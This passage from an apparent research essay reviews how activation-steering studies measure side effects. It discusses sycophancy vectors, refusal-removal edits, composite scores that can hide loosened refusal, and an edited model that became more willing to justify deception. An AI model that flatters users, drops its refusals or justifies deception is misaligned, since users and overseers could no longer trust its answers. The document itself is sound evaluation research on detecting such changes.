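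The researchers tested the larger Qwen model on harder material, a set of 2,451 questions about common misconceptions. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. Steering toward genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and raised sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. The reported ratio of 2.9 falls just short of the study's threshold.

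In a test with several turns of conversation, the vector for sycophantic agreement made the model give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. However, the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, so that measure barely separated the two vectors. The researchers built new vectors from the test's own conversations, so the results don't show that one edit works on several measures.

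Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether sycophancy is a single thing inside a model. To answer that, they only needed to show that some interventions change one behavior much more than the others, and their evidence for this is good. The third grade requires this kind of comparison, but they made it for only three behaviors.

A developer who wants to release a particular edit needs the fourth grade, but the study set no margin for it. The study nearly had the data, because 2,451 questions are enough to test a margin of two percentage points if the edit changes no more than about a tenth of the answers.

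### What steering studies measure

Many steering studies can't get past the first grade because they measure only the target and the quality of the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind. An LLM judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the target concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

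score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A zero for concept, relevance or fluency makes the whole score zero. This prevents an edit from scoring well by producing nonsense, but a fluent, relevant answer that expressed the concept could get the top score even if it contained three false statements.

Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features, steered models worse than simple baselines on this benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that these autoencoders come close to LoRA when researchers select and label the features with supervision. Either way, a higher score on this benchmark isn't evidence that an edit left other traits unchanged.

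A later benchmark includes a target very close to the company's. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered models from dependency toward autonomy, among other traits. They defined each target at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the most general level is an autonomous attitude, the next is language about choosing one's own course, and the most specific is use of the term "self-authored".

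On Gemma-2-9B, a vector built from average differences scored 3.16 out of 4 for expressing personality targets at the general level, while a prompt with three examples scored 2.71. At the most specific level, the vector scored 0.05 and the prompt 3.18, so the vector's success depended heavily on how specific the target was. The scores again cover only the concept, instruction following and fluency, so the company couldn't use them to show that increasing autonomy left refusal unchanged.

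Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on the target, compared with 87.9 for prompting. But across all 50 behaviors, the steered answers averaged only 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting. The researchers had a judging rubric for each behavior, including sycophancy and deception, but applied only the target behavior's rubric to each answer. Applying all 50 rubrics would have shown how steering each behavior affected the other 49, without generating any new answers.

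The verdict on an edit can depend heavily on the measure used. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of steering emotions and personality traits. One emotion-steering method produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of a Llama model's open-ended answers, but the model chose that emotion as its own in only 1.7% of multiple-choice questions. Another method scored 50.3% on the open-ended answers and 85.7% on the multiple-choice questions. For personality, fine-tuning did well on a questionnaire but worse on judged responses to situations and on a classifier of writing style.

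That study also checked for side effects with an existing set of trustworthiness tests. Steering toward joy made it easier to get harmful answers from the model. Steering toward anger made the model's language more toxic but also made it somewhat better at protecting private information. Testing only for harm would have missed this privacy improvement, which still counts against selectivity.

*SteeringSafety* has the broadest coverage of other behaviors, with 18 datasets in nine safety areas. It summarizes each edit with two numbers:

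effectiveness = average of (steered score - original score) / (1 - original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score - original score)²)

Effectiveness covers the target area and entanglement covers the others. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from canceling out, but the average can still be small when one dataset has a severe loss. If the score on one of 16 datasets fell by 40 points and the others stayed the same, entanglement would be only 10 points.

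The ratio of effectiveness to side effects is harder to interpret because the two numbers have different units. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap that an edit closes, so an edit that raises its target from 90% to 95% is 50% effective. If the other scores also change by 5 points, the ratio is 50/5 = 10, even though the target and the other scores moved equally far.

The published ratios have this problem too. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best method for removing refusal had a ratio of 9.68, and the best for reducing bias had 8.37. Refusal removal was more than 50% effective, which implies at least 5 points of entanglement, while bias steering was less than 20% effective, which implies less than 2.5 points. Refusal removal therefore had at least twice the side effects, despite its better ratio.

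The table compares the main results of these studies with those of two others, the sycophancy study and SteerScope, the evaluation suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026):

| Study | Measures of the target | Non-target traits | Random edits as a control | Margin for no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLM judge | None, only relevance and fluency | Not part of the score | Not applicable |
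| Xu and colleagues | LLM judge | None, only instruction following and fluency | No | Not applicable |
| Bas and Novak | LLM judge | None, only relevance and coherence | No | Not applicable |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Questionnaires, judged answers and others | Toxicity, fairness, privacy, truthfulness and others | No | No |
| *SteeringSafety* | Benchmarks, mostly one type per target | The rest of nine safety areas | No | No |
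| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Rates of agreement, classifier for praise | Two related behaviors | Only for detection | No |
| Yang and colleagues | LLM judge | Refusal, bias and truthfulness, plus abilities | Yes, with shuffled labels | No |

*SteeringSafety* discarded steering settings whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. This limit is for choosing among settings and can't replace a margin, because it still allows the probability of a given kind of first token to change by up to 22 percentage points on average.

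None of the main comparisons in the table includes an open-ended search for other changes. One study measures the target in several ways, another measures many other traits, and a third includes a random control. A company that combined these strengths and added margins would have a stronger report than any of the seven.

### A composite score can hide broad loosening

Yang and colleagues tested activation methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, measuring side effects with a composite score. They found that no activation method beat a well-written prompt on the trade-off between effect and side effects. On the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised expression of the target by 1.30 points on a 0-to-2 scale, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

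The composite combines 11 metrics. Six of them measure abilities or the quality of answers, such as mathematics and fluency. The other five are truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each metric where higher is better, the calculation is

degradation = (original score - steered score) / range of the scale

The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. The composite is the unweighted average of the 11 results, so 0.12 means the metrics got worse by an average of 12% of their ranges.

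Improvements count as negative degradation, so they can cancel out losses in the composite. Suppose an edit makes a model comply with 20 percentage points more harmful requests and refuse 20 points fewer harmless ones. These changes add +0.20 and -0.20 to the composite, leaving it unchanged. Broad loosening would produce this pattern, and a reader who saw only the composite would miss it.

The average also dilutes a large loss on a single metric. Changes can cancel within a metric too, because the researchers first average each metric over up to 500 target concepts. For example, steering toward one concept may weaken refusal while steering toward another may strengthen it.

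Yang and colleagues tested whether their conclusion depends on giving the metrics equal weight. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both a stronger effect and a better composite score than the prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws for both models. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, it was unbeaten in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

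The prompt's advantage is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights. But every set of weights still treats an improvement as a benefit, whereas a selective edit should leave the metric unchanged. For example, weak steering improved the smaller model's results on a knowledge test, and some of these gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector. Such gains raise the composite score even though they are side effects of the edit's direction.

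The methods also rank differently on the separate metrics. On the larger model, refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics, so a method that scored well overall could score poorly on that metric.

A language model wrote the winning prompts, one for each concept. A generic fixed sentence did worse on the smaller model, raising expression of the concept by 0.77 points instead of 0.96 and lowering relevance by 0.30 instead of 0.11. The company should therefore compare its edit with a carefully written prompt, since a poor one would make the edit look better than it is.

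These results may not carry over to value edits. In these tests, a response should mention the target concept even where it doesn't fit the question, so some loss of relevance is part of the task. An edit that gives more weight to a student's wishes doesn't require the model to change the subject. Both models are also small and date from 2024. The company still needs to show that its edit has some advantage over a prompt.

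### What a report on a value edit should contain

Each item guards against a failure that one of the studies has already shown:

- **The exact edit and how the makers chose it**, including the layer, the strength and the system prompt. In the sycophancy study, steering the same behavior passed at some layers and failed at others.
- **Evidence that the measures separate the traits.** A profile based only on a good impression matched human personality data almost as well as simulated respondents did.
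- **Predictions and margins fixed before the test.** Otherwise the makers can explain any side effect as part of the value, or widen the margin until every trait passes.
- **The target on several kinds of measure, with new wording.** One emotion edit worked in 72.7% of open-ended answers and 1.7% of multiple-choice ones.
- **The raw change and confidence interval for every trait**, next to any composite. More harmful compliance and fewer false refusals can add up to zero.
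- **Several random edits and a well-written prompt for comparison.** A single random vector can be very unrepresentative.
- **Refusal of borderline requests and of harmless ones**, with the edit applied and reversed. Some edits left refusal of plain harmful requests almost intact but weakened it on harder ones.
- **Results near the training data and far from it, in topic and in format.** Misalignment that was nearly absent from standard questions returned when the requested format resembled the training data.
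- **An open-ended comparison of answers, tested on a small planted change.** This kind of search found that a model edited to change ten facts had become more willing to justify deception.
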